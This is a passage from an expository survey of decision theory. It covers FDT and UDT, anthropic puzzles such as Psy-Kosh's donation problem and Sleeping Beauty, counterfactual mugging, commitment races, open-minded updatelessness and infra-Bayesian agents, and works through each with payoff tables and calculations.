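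The charge does not apply to policy-level FDT when the agents choose from the same beliefs and share a goal, such as maximising the average payoff over the roles they might have. It is harder to say whether the theory endorses itself when the agents already know their roles. An original that is sure it will be the guard would want its copy to follow a policy chosen from the original's beliefs, but a selfish copy would prefer to follow almost any other theory. Similarly, an agent that knows it will be the designated volunteer would be better off if it alone refused.

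Testing whether any version of FDT endorses itself is also difficult because it requires working out what would happen if the theory's output were different. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argues that this problem is not well-posed. In jessicata's view, the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist, and nobody can adequately formalise the theory without them. Yudkowsky and Soares had called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical".

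This difficulty also applies to choosing a policy, since a deterministic program can't adopt a different policy or return a different action. The calculations for the guard and the inmate avoid it by assuming that both twins run the same program, so any change to the program's output for "guard" applies to whichever twin has that role.

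## Learning that you are the one who decides

The guard and the inmate learn nothing about the rest of the world from their roles, because every game has one of each. But a role is evidence when an organiser gives it to many people in some circumstances and to few in others. Anyone who receives it then has reason to think that many people did.

### Ten people and one donation

The LessWrong contributor Psy-Kosh devised a problem of this kind. Ten people want to raise as much money as they can for a charity, and they may agree on a plan before going into separate rooms. An organiser then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider"; if tails, he makes nine of them deciders. Each person learns only whether he or she is a decider. Every decider says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser makes a single donation, or none if the deciders disagree.

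| All deciders say | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) | Expected donation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| Nay | $700 | $700 | $700 |

The ten should plan to say "nay". But suppose one of them learns that she is a decider. She had a 10% chance of being one given heads and a 90% chance given tails, so her probability for tails rises from 50% to 90%. If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, "yea" appears to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, while "nay" is still worth $700. Every decider can do the same calculation, but if they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average.

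The 90% probability of tails is correct. In 20 games, half of them heads, the organiser appoints 10 + 90 = 100 deciders, and 90 of them are in games where the coin landed tails. A decider who bet her own money on tails at even odds would win nine times out of ten. But the organiser makes only 20 donations. If deciders say "yea", the charity gets 10 × $100 + 10 × $1,000 = $11,000, and if they say "nay", it gets 20 × $700 = $14,000. The figure of $910 is an average over deciders, so it counts each $1,000 donation nine times and each $100 donation once.

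A decider can correct for this by keeping the 90% but crediting herself with only her share of the donation. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These are a fifth of $550 and $700, because there are five deciders on average.

UDT recommends "nay" without dividing anything, because a decider who keeps her prior also counts the worlds in which other people who reason as she does make the choice instead of her.

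| Her role and the coin | Prior probability | Donation if deciders say "yea" | Donation if deciders say "nay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider, tails | 45% | $1,000 | $700 |
| Decider, heads | 5% | $100 | $700 |
| Not a decider, tails | 5% | $1,000 | $700 |
| Not a decider, heads | 45% | $100 | $700 |

The worlds in which she is a decider contribute $455 to the value of "yea" and $350 to that of "nay". The worlds in which she is not contribute $95 and $350. Updating drops the last two rows and doubles the rest, which turns $455 into $910. The dropped rows contain most of the losses from a policy of saying "yea".

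In *SUDT*, Fallenstein (2014) calls this type of case a "probably counterfactual mugging". The person who pays Omega does so for the sake of a world that the coin has ruled out, whereas the decider says "nay" mainly for the sake of worlds that have become improbable. In Fallenstein's version, a coin has one chance in 1,000 of landing heads. Omega questions a million people if it lands heads, and one of them at random if it lands tails. Humanity survives only if everyone Omega questions correctly says how the coin landed. Anyone who hears the question should be about 99.9% sure of heads. Yet humanity survives one time in 1,000 if everyone's policy is to answer "heads", and 999 times in 1,000 if everyone's policy is to answer "tails".

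The 90% would be a good guide to action if the payoffs were different. Suppose everyone is selfish and each decider keeps the money instead of giving it to charity, so nine deciders who say "yea" get $1,000 each. Each of the ten people can then expect $455 from a plan of "yea" and $350 from a plan of "nay". A decider who updates compares $910 with $700, so she also prefers "yea". She counts nine payments after tails, which is correct here because each of the nine deciders is paid separately.

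### Whether the other answers move with hers

The mistaken $910 figure assumes both that the decider should update and that the others will answer as she does, whichever answer she gives. An agent following CDT makes only the first assumption and treats the others' answers as fixed.

Suppose she expects the others to say "nay". If she says "yea", the charity gets nothing after tails and $100 after heads, for an expected donation of $10. Saying "nay" gives an expected $700. If she expects the others to say "yea", the expected donation is $910 if she also says "yea" and $70 if she says "nay". She therefore gives the answer she expects from the others. If she is sure that they will all agree but doesn't know on which answer, she says "yea" when she thinks they are more than about 45% likely to say "yea".

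| | Takes the other answers as fixed | Assumes the others answer as she does |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on being a decider | does what she expects of the others | says "yea" |
| Keeps her prior | does what she expects of the others | says "nay" |

Keeping the prior makes no difference in the first column, because her own answer has no effect in the worlds where she isn't a decider. Updating causes trouble only when she also counts the effect of everyone's answer as her own. FDT belongs in the bottom right-hand corner if the deciders run the same function and nothing relevant distinguishes them. They then share the observation "decider", so choosing the function's output for that observation determines all their answers.

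### Copies in green rooms

Psy-Kosh was responding to Yudkowsky's *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009), which makes the same point with copies of one person. The coin is a digit of pi that you don't know. If it is 1 ("heads"), an experimenter makes 18 copies of you in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it is 0 ("tails"), the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to give each of them $1 and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The experimenter does this if they all say yes, but if their answers conflict, everyone loses $50. You care equally about all the copies.

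After heads, the copies gain a total of 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 from the exchange. After tails, they lose 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52. Beforehand, a policy of saying yes has an expected value of 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20. If you wake in a green room and update to 90% for heads, the expected value becomes 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60.

Yudkowsky first suspected that the problem came from adding up the welfare of a varying number of friends. But it also arises when the agent cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. In this version, the occupants of the green rooms decide on a bet that creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. The bet's expected value is −1 paperclip before updating and +0.6 after. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that foresaw this would change itself to stop updating on *anthropic* evidence, meaning evidence about which observer it is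 or whether it exists at all.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that responsibility be divided among the copies. A copy in a green room would be 1/18 responsible for the extra paperclip and half responsible for the three lost ones, so the bet would be worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips. Yudkowsky found the idea distasteful but said he was no happier with the alternative. Giving up anthropic evidence altogether seems to leave an agent no grounds for denying that it is a Boltzmann brain, a brain with false memories assembled by random motions of matter. One commenter answers that an agent following UDT needn't decide whether it is a Boltzmann brain, because it is choosing for every instance of itself and its choices matter most for the instances that aren't.

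In the comment *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, Psy-Kosh keeps all the figures the same but replaces the copies with 20 people who draw marbles from a bucket. The bucket holds 18 green marbles and two red ones, or the reverse, and everyone who draws green gets a vote. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point, particularly because nobody disputes that someone who draws green should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green.

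So the advice is inconsistent even without copying. Copying does guarantee that the voters will answer alike, which 20 strangers might not. It also makes the 90% figure controversial, because one can argue that a copy who was certain to wake in some room has learned nothing about the digit. Copying also raises the question of how much copies should care about one another, which people drawing marbles can settle as any group would.

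### What Sleeping Beauty should pay

The standard example in that controversy is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

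"Halfers" answer 1/2, since she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3, since in the long run only a third of her wakings follow heads. Each answer reflects a general principle. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, one keeps the ordinary probability of each world and treats oneself as a random observer within it. Under the *self-indication assumption*, one reasons as if selected at random from all the observers who might exist, which favours worlds with more of them. Both are rules for *self-locating beliefs*, which are beliefs about where in the world one is.

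In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) avoids choosing between them by asking what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she can commit to a maximum price using only the coin's ordinary probabilities.

Suppose she wants the money for a cause. At a price of £*x*, she gains 2 × (1 − *x*) after tails, because she buys twice, and loses *x* after heads. The average is 1 − 1.5*x*, so she should pay up to 67p. A Beauty who cares about the total welfare of her wakings should pay the same. If she cares about their *average* welfare, she gains only 1 − *x* after tails and should pay at most 50p. One would expect the first price from a thirder and the second from a halfer, though both calculations use a probability of 1/2.

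The average also depends on which people she cares about. If they include ten others, her maximum rises to about 65p, and it approaches 67p as the population grows. Armstrong compares this with a familiar weakness of the self-sampling assumption, whose probabilities depend on which group of observers one thinks one belongs to.

Selfishness is ambiguous in another version, where the experimenters create one woman after heads and two after tails. Call the two possible women Beauty and Snow White, each equally likely to be the one created after heads. After tails, a selfish Beauty values only her own coupon. After heads, she may or may not care about what happens if the one woman is Snow White, who is exactly like her. If she doesn't care, which Armstrong calls physical selfishness, she loses *x* with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − *x* with probability 1/2, so she pays up to 67p. If she does,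 which he calls psychological selfishness, she loses *x* with probability 1/2 and pays up to 50p.

| What Beauty cares about | Most she should pay |
|---|---|
| A cause | 67p |
| Total welfare of her copies | 67p |
| Average welfare of her copies | 50p |
| Herself, physically | 67p |
| Herself, psychologically | 50p |

The prices for selfish agents are less well supported than the others. A Beauty who is devoted to a cause can commit herself on Sunday, because her later selves will share her aim. Selfish copies have conflicting aims, so Armstrong adds a principle that agents should decide alike whenever their linked choices lead to the same payoffs. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could object that this assumes an evidential theory. He defends the principle as a deal that all selfish agents would like everyone to keep.

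*Anthropic decision theory* extends the method to agents who aren't identical. It relies on *self-confirming linkings*, which are beliefs about how two agents' choices are related that come true if both agents hold them. For example, if two players in a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will choose alike, both cooperate, and the belief is true. The belief that they will choose differently isn't self-confirming, because if both hold it, both defect. An agent following the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who will do the same, and then maximises expected utility with the ordinary probabilities. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. He doesn't claim that it is ideal, since agents who differ still need an agreed way to share their gains.

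Armstrong then argues that probability is the wrong tool for self-locating questions. Psy-Kosh's problem suggests that this diagnosis is incomplete, because the decider's 90% is an ordinary probability and relying on it still leads her to the wrong choice. In both problems, the right choice depends on how the payoffs add up. Beauty's cause gains twice after tails, so the extra weight for tails is correct in her case, but the charity gets only one donation however many people decide on it.

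### Pairing a belief with a decision theory

A Beauty who ignores her Sunday plans and relies on the beliefs she has when she wakes can still reach 67p in two ways. If she is a thirder and follows CDT, she considers only the coupon in front of her, whose expected value is 2/3 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x*. If she is a halfer and follows EDT, she reasons that she will buy on both days or neither, so tails counts double in her payoffs instead of her probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies general forms of both pairings as alternatives to choosing the best policy in advance.

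A thirder who follows EDT gives tails double weight twice, once in her credence and once in her payoff. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x*, so she pays up to 80p. At that price she loses 20p on average, calculated with Sunday's probabilities. Psy-Kosh's decider made the same mistake when she arrived at $910.

Some people take this as a reason for followers of EDT to reject the self-indication assumption. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) replies that the assumption has its own justification as a rule for belief, and that working badly with a decision theory doesn't refute it. The marble case supports this reply, since the people drawing marbles have a plainly correct belief that still leads to a bad vote. But an agent who follows EDT still ends up with correct beliefs and a plan it would have paid to avoid.

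*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz 2025) describes another case of agreement. Beauty bets a fraction *b* of her wealth on tails each time she wakes, at even odds, and wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many repetitions. Beforehand she maximises ½ log(1 − *b*) + log(1 + *b*). As a thirder who has just woken, she maximises ⅓ log(1 − *b*) + ⅔ log(1 + *b*), which is 2/3 of the first expression. Both are highest when she bets a third of her wealth. The two views agree because the logarithm turns repeated multiplication into a sum with one term per bet, so the payoffs again come once per waking. A halfer who judged each bet alone would bet nothing, but one who took account of both wakings after tails would also bet a third.

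### "Consistent with" and "always selects"

These agreements are instances of a general result. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, in a broad class of problems where an agent forgets, the policy that is best in advance is always consistent with CDT and thirding. Jessica Taylor proved a similar theorem in 2016 for agents with no memory, whose choice depends only on what they currently observe. In her theorem, the agent knows how its world works, may randomise, and acts a finite number of times on average. The theorem also covers predictors if they run exact copies of the agent.

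Here, a policy is "consistent" with CDT if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere sees no gain in acting differently on a single occasion. The agent judges this using self-locating beliefs that match how often it would end up in each situation under the policy, as the self-indication assumption requires.

We can see why the theorem holds by treating the ten people in Psy-Kosh's problem as a single forgetful agent who makes each decider's choice in turn. (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues also give team games as examples of imperfect recall in *Imperfect-Recall Games*.) Suppose that all deciders say "nay", and then each starts saying "yea" 1% of the time. A decider who switches alone changes the expected donation from $700 to $10. There are five deciders on average, so the expected donation falls by about 5 × 0.01 × $690 = $34.50. A small change in policy always changes its value by about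 the causal gain or loss from one switch, multiplied by the expected number of switches. No small change can improve the best policy, so no single switch can look beneficial either.

The converse fails, because the test covers only small changes. If all deciders say "yea", a decider who switches alone reduces the expected donation from $910 to $70. This policy is therefore also consistent with CDT, although it is worth only $550. A third consistent policy is to say "yea" with a probability of about 71%, which makes both answers look equally good to each decider. The deciders then disagree so often that the charity gets about $160 on average, the worst result that any shared policy can produce. The theory of an agent that updates in this way allows it to settle on "nay" but does not require it to. UDT1.1 selects "nay" because it compares whole policies.

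*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, extends the result to predictors and twins that aren't exact copies. In the simplest example, a predictor in Newcomb's problem is 75% accurate. One can model her as tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random. A thirder then gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation. Taking one box causes the agent to gain $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and lose $1,000 if it isn't, so CDT favours taking one box by about $332,667 in expectation.

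A harder example shows again how little consistency guarantees. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must decide twice, with amnesia in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea thinks that Theodora is like her but more indecisive. Each of Theodora's choices behaves as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder gives probability 1/7 to being the real one. Three policies are consistent with CDT and these beliefs:

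| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected utility in advance | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | neither best nor worst |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | worst of all policies |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | best of all policies |

The general version doesn't require literal simulations. It assigns the agent some probability of being any part of the world that responds to its policy, giving more weight to parts that respond more strongly. Cooper and colleagues allow this even when the other part's situation looks different from the agent's own. Otherwise the result would fail for a twin in differently coloured shoes, because the agent could tell that it wasn't that twin and would ignore the connection.

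Their theorem that the best policy is always consistent with CDT has two main conditions. The other parties must randomise independently each time they act, and their behaviour must change smoothly as the agent's policy changes. A predictor breaks the second condition if it fills the opaque box only when the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 90%. The best policy is then to take one box exactly 90% of the time. Lowering that probability slightly would cost the agent the million, while raising it slightly wouldn't change what the predictor does, so the predictor's behaviour has no single rate of change from which to calculate self-locating beliefs. Cooper and colleagues use jumps like this to prove that CDT can't always reach the best policy. Their proof covers any self-locating beliefs that give some probability to being each exact copy of the agent that may exist, and none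 to being in a situation that can't arise.

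## Which beliefs the policy is chosen from

UDT1.1 selects "nay" for Psy-Kosh's ten people because it ranks whole policies using a prior, which the organiser's fair coin supplies. Most decisions have no such coin to set the prior. The policy an agent "would have precommitted to" depends on when it would have precommitted and what it knew at the time, and a small change in either can reverse the recommendation.

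### The break-even prior

In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 after heads. After tails, it gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid. Suppose the coin may be biased, and let *h* be the agent's prior probability of heads. If Omega never errs, refusing is worth nothing and paying is worth:

(1 − *h*) × $10,000 − *h* × $100 = $10,000 − *h* × $10,100

Paying is therefore better only if *h* is below 10,000/10,100, or about 99.01%.

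| Prior probability of heads | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 90% | $910 |
| 99% | $1 |
| 99.9% | −$89.90 |

An agent whose prior for heads is 99.9% should refuse, even if it never updates on anything, because it would have turned the bet down before the toss.

So the case for paying depends on where the agent gets *h*. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* considers the source of the usual value, 0.5. The agent gets it from Omega's own statement that the coin was fair, but in *Counterfactual Mugging* the agent first hears of the game after the toss. To get 0.5, it has to construct a state of belief it was never in, by accepting what Omega says about the game and setting aside what Omega says about the result.

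An agent's actual beliefs before it met Omega would include many other possibilities. In *In defense of open-minded UDT*, the decision theorist Abram Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update. Paying Omega on Earth then has an expected value of 0.5 × $4,950, so an agent following UDT refuses if the lizards' reward exceeds $4,950. If the chance of Lizard World is only one in 1,000, a reward of about $5 million is enough to make it refuse. As with No-mega, the agent can't dismiss Lizard World just because it sees that it is on Earth.

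A commenter objected that a broad prior would also contain lizards with the opposite taste, and that the two kinds might cancel out. Demski admitted he had overstated the problem, but he doubts that everything would cancel. He thinks an agent with a broad prior would often act more for the sake of such worlds than for the one it is in.

### A digit of pi

Omega can replace the coin with a mathematical fact. Suppose it asks for $100 because some distant binary digit of pi is 0, and says it would have given $10,000 if the digit had been 1. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so paying looks as good as it did with the coin.

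Suppose the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is 0. If it still pays, it is giving half its weight to a case it can prove impossible, whereas the coin could have landed the other way. To pay, the agent has to ignore the proof about this digit but keep nearly everything else, including the arithmetic it needs to see that $10,000 is more than $100.

Demski finds no natural place to draw that line. In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, he asks how many shortcuts for recognising primes the agent should use when betting on whether a large number is prime. With the usual stakes, the answer changes the decision. Suppose Omega picks a 100-digit number at random. The number is not prime, so Omega asks the agent for $100, but it would have given the agent $10,000 if the number were prime. Paying is worthwhile if the agent's probability that the number is prime exceeds 0.99%.

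| What the agent has taken into account | Probability that the number is prime | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It has 100 digits | about 0.44% | refuse |
| It is also odd | about 0.87% | refuse |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | about 1.3% | pay |
| It has a known factor | 0% | refuse |

Any of the first three rows could serve as a prior, and UDT has no rule for choosing among them. The agent must also consider how Omega chose its question. If Omega looks for complicated statements that are false, the agent should refuse no matter how unsure it is about the particular statement, because it would never meet the favourable case.

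One commenter suggested that the agent spend a short, fixed time choosing a program with high expected utility and then run that program permanently. The program could calculate digits when that was useful and still pay Omega. Demski replied that the agent's beliefs after so short a time might be very bad, which could lead it to choose a very bad program. An agent that updates can correct a bad start, but one that treats its first beliefs as its prior uses later proofs only in the ways that are best according to those beliefs.

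Even with a good prior, UDT can give advice that is hard to keep following. In another of Demski's cases, Omega asks for another $100 every week because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week instead. The calculation is the same each time, so UDT recommends paying forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

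Demski sketches an alternative that treats the choice as a bargain between the two outcomes. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. Maximising the average of its final balances in the two outcomes means paying all five times. Maximising their product, which is one standard model of a fair bargain, means paying twice, because $300 × $20,500 is slightly more than $200 × $30,500. The agent keeps some of the gain from not updating without ruining itself in the world it is actually in. Demski presents this as a toy analysis, and it doesn't explain why the losing side would bargain at all, since the winning side has nothing to offer it.

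*Doubts about Updatelessness* (Diffractor, 2018) questions whether the version of the problem that uses a mathematical fact is well defined. To decide whether to give the prize, Omega must work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. Suppose the digit is 1, the favourable value, and two agents know it. One calculates the digit in an obvious way, so Omega can alter the result in its simulation, and the simulated agent believes the digit is 0 and refuses to pay. The other calculates it in such a roundabout way that Omega's alteration misses it. The simulated agent still believes the digit is 1, thinks it costs nothing to promise payment in a case that can't arise, and pays. Only the second agent gets the prize, though the two differ only in how they calculate the digit. Diffractor concludes that the problem is unfair because it rewards a way of thinking instead of a choice.

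### Committing before looking

An agent that chooses its policy early risks choosing badly, but waiting to learn more can put it at a disadvantage against other agents. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that care only about the consequences of their acts can come under pressure to commit before they have thought. The simplest example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. In each cell below, the first number is your payoff.

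| | The other swerves | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **You dare** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who looks before committing gives the other driver a reason to commit. If you see that the other driver has thrown out her steering wheel, your best reply is to swerve and lose 1. If you throw yours out first and she sees it, she swerves and you gain 1.

Suppose each driver can either commit to daring without looking, or wait and respond to what the other does. If both wait, they both swerve. If a driver assigns probability *q* to the other committing without looking, the expected payoff is (1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q* from committing and −*q* from waiting, so committing is better if *q* is below 10%. If both drivers put *q* at 5%, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both commit and each loses 10.

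Kokotajlo points out that "first" here refers to what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. An agent can learn about another just by reasoning about it, so a driver who works out that her opponent is stubborn is in the same position as one who has seen the steering wheel fly out. Thinking less can therefore be an advantage. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo expects such agents to want to become updateless as early as possible.

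Commitment races can be dangerous even when the agents have good intentions. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish bullies. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each regards some of the other's demands as bullying, and when they meet years later they go to war. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem. He says he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.

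A later essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, first argued that an agent can avoid another party's influence by not simulating that party until it has committed. Within days its author found a possibly fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposed method could stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

### Updating on some things and not others

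Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that these difficulties come from a basic trade-off. The more an agent lets its action depend on what it learns, the better it can respond, and the more others can gain by controlling what it learns. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it will react to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted.

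Soto agreed, but replied that the agent must still use its *prior* to decide which information its actions should depend on. In the game of chicken, an updateless driver can safely look at the other car, because she will still dare if daring was the best policy according to her prior. Being able to look safely doesn't help when both drivers' priors put *q* at 5%. An agent also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

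Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve this. A Go player who improves will beat humans more easily but will still find a copy of itself just as hard to beat. Similarly, smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate and to get a little more than their share. This is a reason to doubt that coordination will be easy, but it doesn't show that coordination will fail, and Soto concedes that cooperation might improve faster than trickery.

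An agent can update on some facts and not others. Diffractor gives an example in which it should look at a hint about an outcome before choosing its policy for that outcome. A policy of paying gains $2 if the outcome is favourable and loses $1 if it isn't. The hint is favourable half the time. The favourable outcome has a probability of 75% after a favourable hint and 25% after an unfavourable one. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Paying only after a favourable hint is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

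This works only if Omega keeps the hint the same when it imagines the other outcome. If so, the agent should update on the hint but not on the outcome. Diffractor suggests that, in general, an agent should update on everything that will stay the same in the predictor's hypothetical scenario, and then choose a policy for the rest. The agent can follow this rule only if it knows what the predictor will hold fixed.

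A commenter on Soto's essay suggested that the agent update on what it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still pay Omega after a coin toss. It would lose money if Omega used digits of pi instead, which the commenter accepted because such cases are rare. Soto replied that calculation and observation may not be sharply distinct, and that other agents might still exploit the advantages of committing before they calculate.

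Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates the cases by who benefits. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out her forecast. If it does so and then responds to the forecast, it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so she leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent settles its policy before working out the forecast, it takes one box and gets the million itself. Demski calls such cases *all-upside*. Counterfactual mugging is *mixed-upside* because the agent that pays gets nothing, and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes in.

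Demski suggests handling all-upside cases with one reliable mechanism and accepting a weaker guarantee for mixed-upside ones. All-upside cases depend much less on the prior, since the agent that chooses is better off whatever the exact probabilities were. The proposal gives up some stability because, as one commenter noted, an agent that expects to meet Omega tomorrow would change itself today into one that pays. Demski answers that if such stability is incompatible with uncertainty about mathematics, one may have to do without it.

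### Revising the prior

An agent may also have overlooked a possibility altogether, which is different from giving it a low probability. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, examine what an updateless agent should do when such a possibility occurs to it. In their example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly and moves first. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare regardless, and dares if she would give way. A "crazy" predictor always dares. With the payoffs used above, and a prior probability *c* that the predictor is crazy, Alice's options are:

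| If Alice sees the predictor dare, she will | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| dare | 1 | −10 | 1 − 11*c* |
| swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should plan to swerve if *c* is above 2/11, or about 18%. But suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare, and expects the predictor to swerve. Then she sees the predictor dare, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that the predictor may be crazy.

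A *closed-minded* Alice keeps to her plan. An *open-minded* one asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of crazy predictors, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. She doesn't count the predictor's move as evidence, whereas an Alice who updated on it would always swerve on seeing the predictor dare. If the open-minded Alice decides that *c* should have been 10%, she dares, because daring has an expected payoff of −0.1 and swerving gets −1. If she decides on 50%, she swerves, because the expected payoff of daring is then −4.5.

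Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable. A normal predictor who foresees that she will settle on 50% can dare on purpose, to make her think of crazy predictors and give way. She then gets −1, while a closed-minded Alice would have got 1 against the same predictor. Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would let someone exploit it, but they prefer the exploitable one. In this case, the version that refuses would keep daring, with an expected payoff of −4.5 by Alice's revised prior.

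Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this brings back the commitment race. If another agent can change Alice's prior by doing something she hadn't thought of, that agent has a reason to commit to strange threats before she does. Macé and colleagues replied that such a threat only draws her attention to something she would have wanted to consider from the start. That is a good reason for Alice to revise her prior, but it doesn't remove the other agent's incentive to make the threat. How much open-mindedness harms her depends on how readily she gives weight to a new possibility because someone has acted it out, and Macé and colleagues don't say how she should set that weight.

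### Dai's doubts, and whose prior it is

By 2023 Dai was no longer confident in his own theory, writing in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was "really not sure" whether UDT was on the right track. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this work as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance.

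Some of Dai's doubts concern values. People seem to care about themselves in particular, as the selfish guard and inmate did, but such goals make an agent disagree with its copies. UDT avoids this conflict only because its utility function cannot represent such goals. It also treats competing views about Sleeping Beauty as differences in what she cares about, and Dai wonders whether that is right and where those preferences would come from.

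He is also troubled by how UDT agents do against other kinds of agents. Suppose a population has mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, and nobody can tell which are which. Pairs of them play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the twin case. The UDT agents cooperate because most of their partners reason as they do. The CDT agents defect, which pays $1,000 more whatever the partner does, so they do better on average than the UDT agents. He also worries about commitment races, particularly those in which agents compete to commit before calculating. Finally, he sees no clear way to make an agent updateless about mathematics.

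Finally, UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and treat its connection with other agents as a mathematical question. Humans can't do that. Demski adds that we don't have a definite prior either. He imagines building an AI system that follows UDT and has exactly the right goals, and asks what prior to give it. Humans might narrow their own prior to two candidates without being able to tell which is theirs. If the system splits its weight evenly between the two and never updates, it may sacrifice a great deal for the wrong one. We would want it to find out which is right and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position and should revise their prior as they learn which one they endorse.

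UDT would often do this anyway, by choosing a policy of finding out and acting on the answer, but not always. Suppose a system doesn't know whether it should value rainbows or puppies, and will learn which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies do. The best policy is to make whichever turns out to matter, which has an average value of 95. But suppose each goal also counts what the system would make in the world where the *other* goal is correct. Always making rainbows then scores 200 by the rainbow goal and 0 by the puppy goal, an average of 100. Finding out and acting on the answer still averages 95, so the system makes rainbows whatever it learns. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" and thinks they are hard to keep out of a broad prior.

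His remedy removes the guarantee that an agent will never want to bind its later self, because someone could penalise the agent for revising its prior, just as Omega penalises it for updating on the coin.

### Keeping account of unobserved branches

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy set out in 2020, lets an agent do without a single exact prior. The agent can hold several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy whose lowest expected value across them is highest. When it observes something, it keeps a record of its policy's value in the branches the observation rules out.

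An invented example shows why the record matters. A signal arrives half the time under both hypotheses, and the agent must then choose to be bold or cautious.

| | Bold after the signal | Cautious after the signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0 | 4 | 20 |

Before the signal arrives, a plan to be bold is worth 5 under the first hypothesis and 10 under the second, so its worst value is 5. A plan to be cautious is worth 2 and 12, so its worst value is 2. The agent should therefore plan to be bold. But if it ignores the last column once the signal arrives, the worst value is 0 for boldness and 4 for caution, so it abandons its plan. An infra-Bayesian agent adds an *offset* to each hypothesis for the branch that didn't happen, here 0 for the first and 0.5 × 20 = 10 for the second. This restores the original comparison, so the agent stays bold.

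Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent of this kind and tested it on simple problems in which its situation doesn't change from one choice to the next. When it had no grounds for assigning probabilities to the possible environments, its worst-case losses were smaller than those of ordinary learning agents. It also learned to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Counterfactual mugging would be a harder test because the value of the branch that didn't happen depends on what the agent does in the one that did, so the agent would need to work out a separate offset for each policy.

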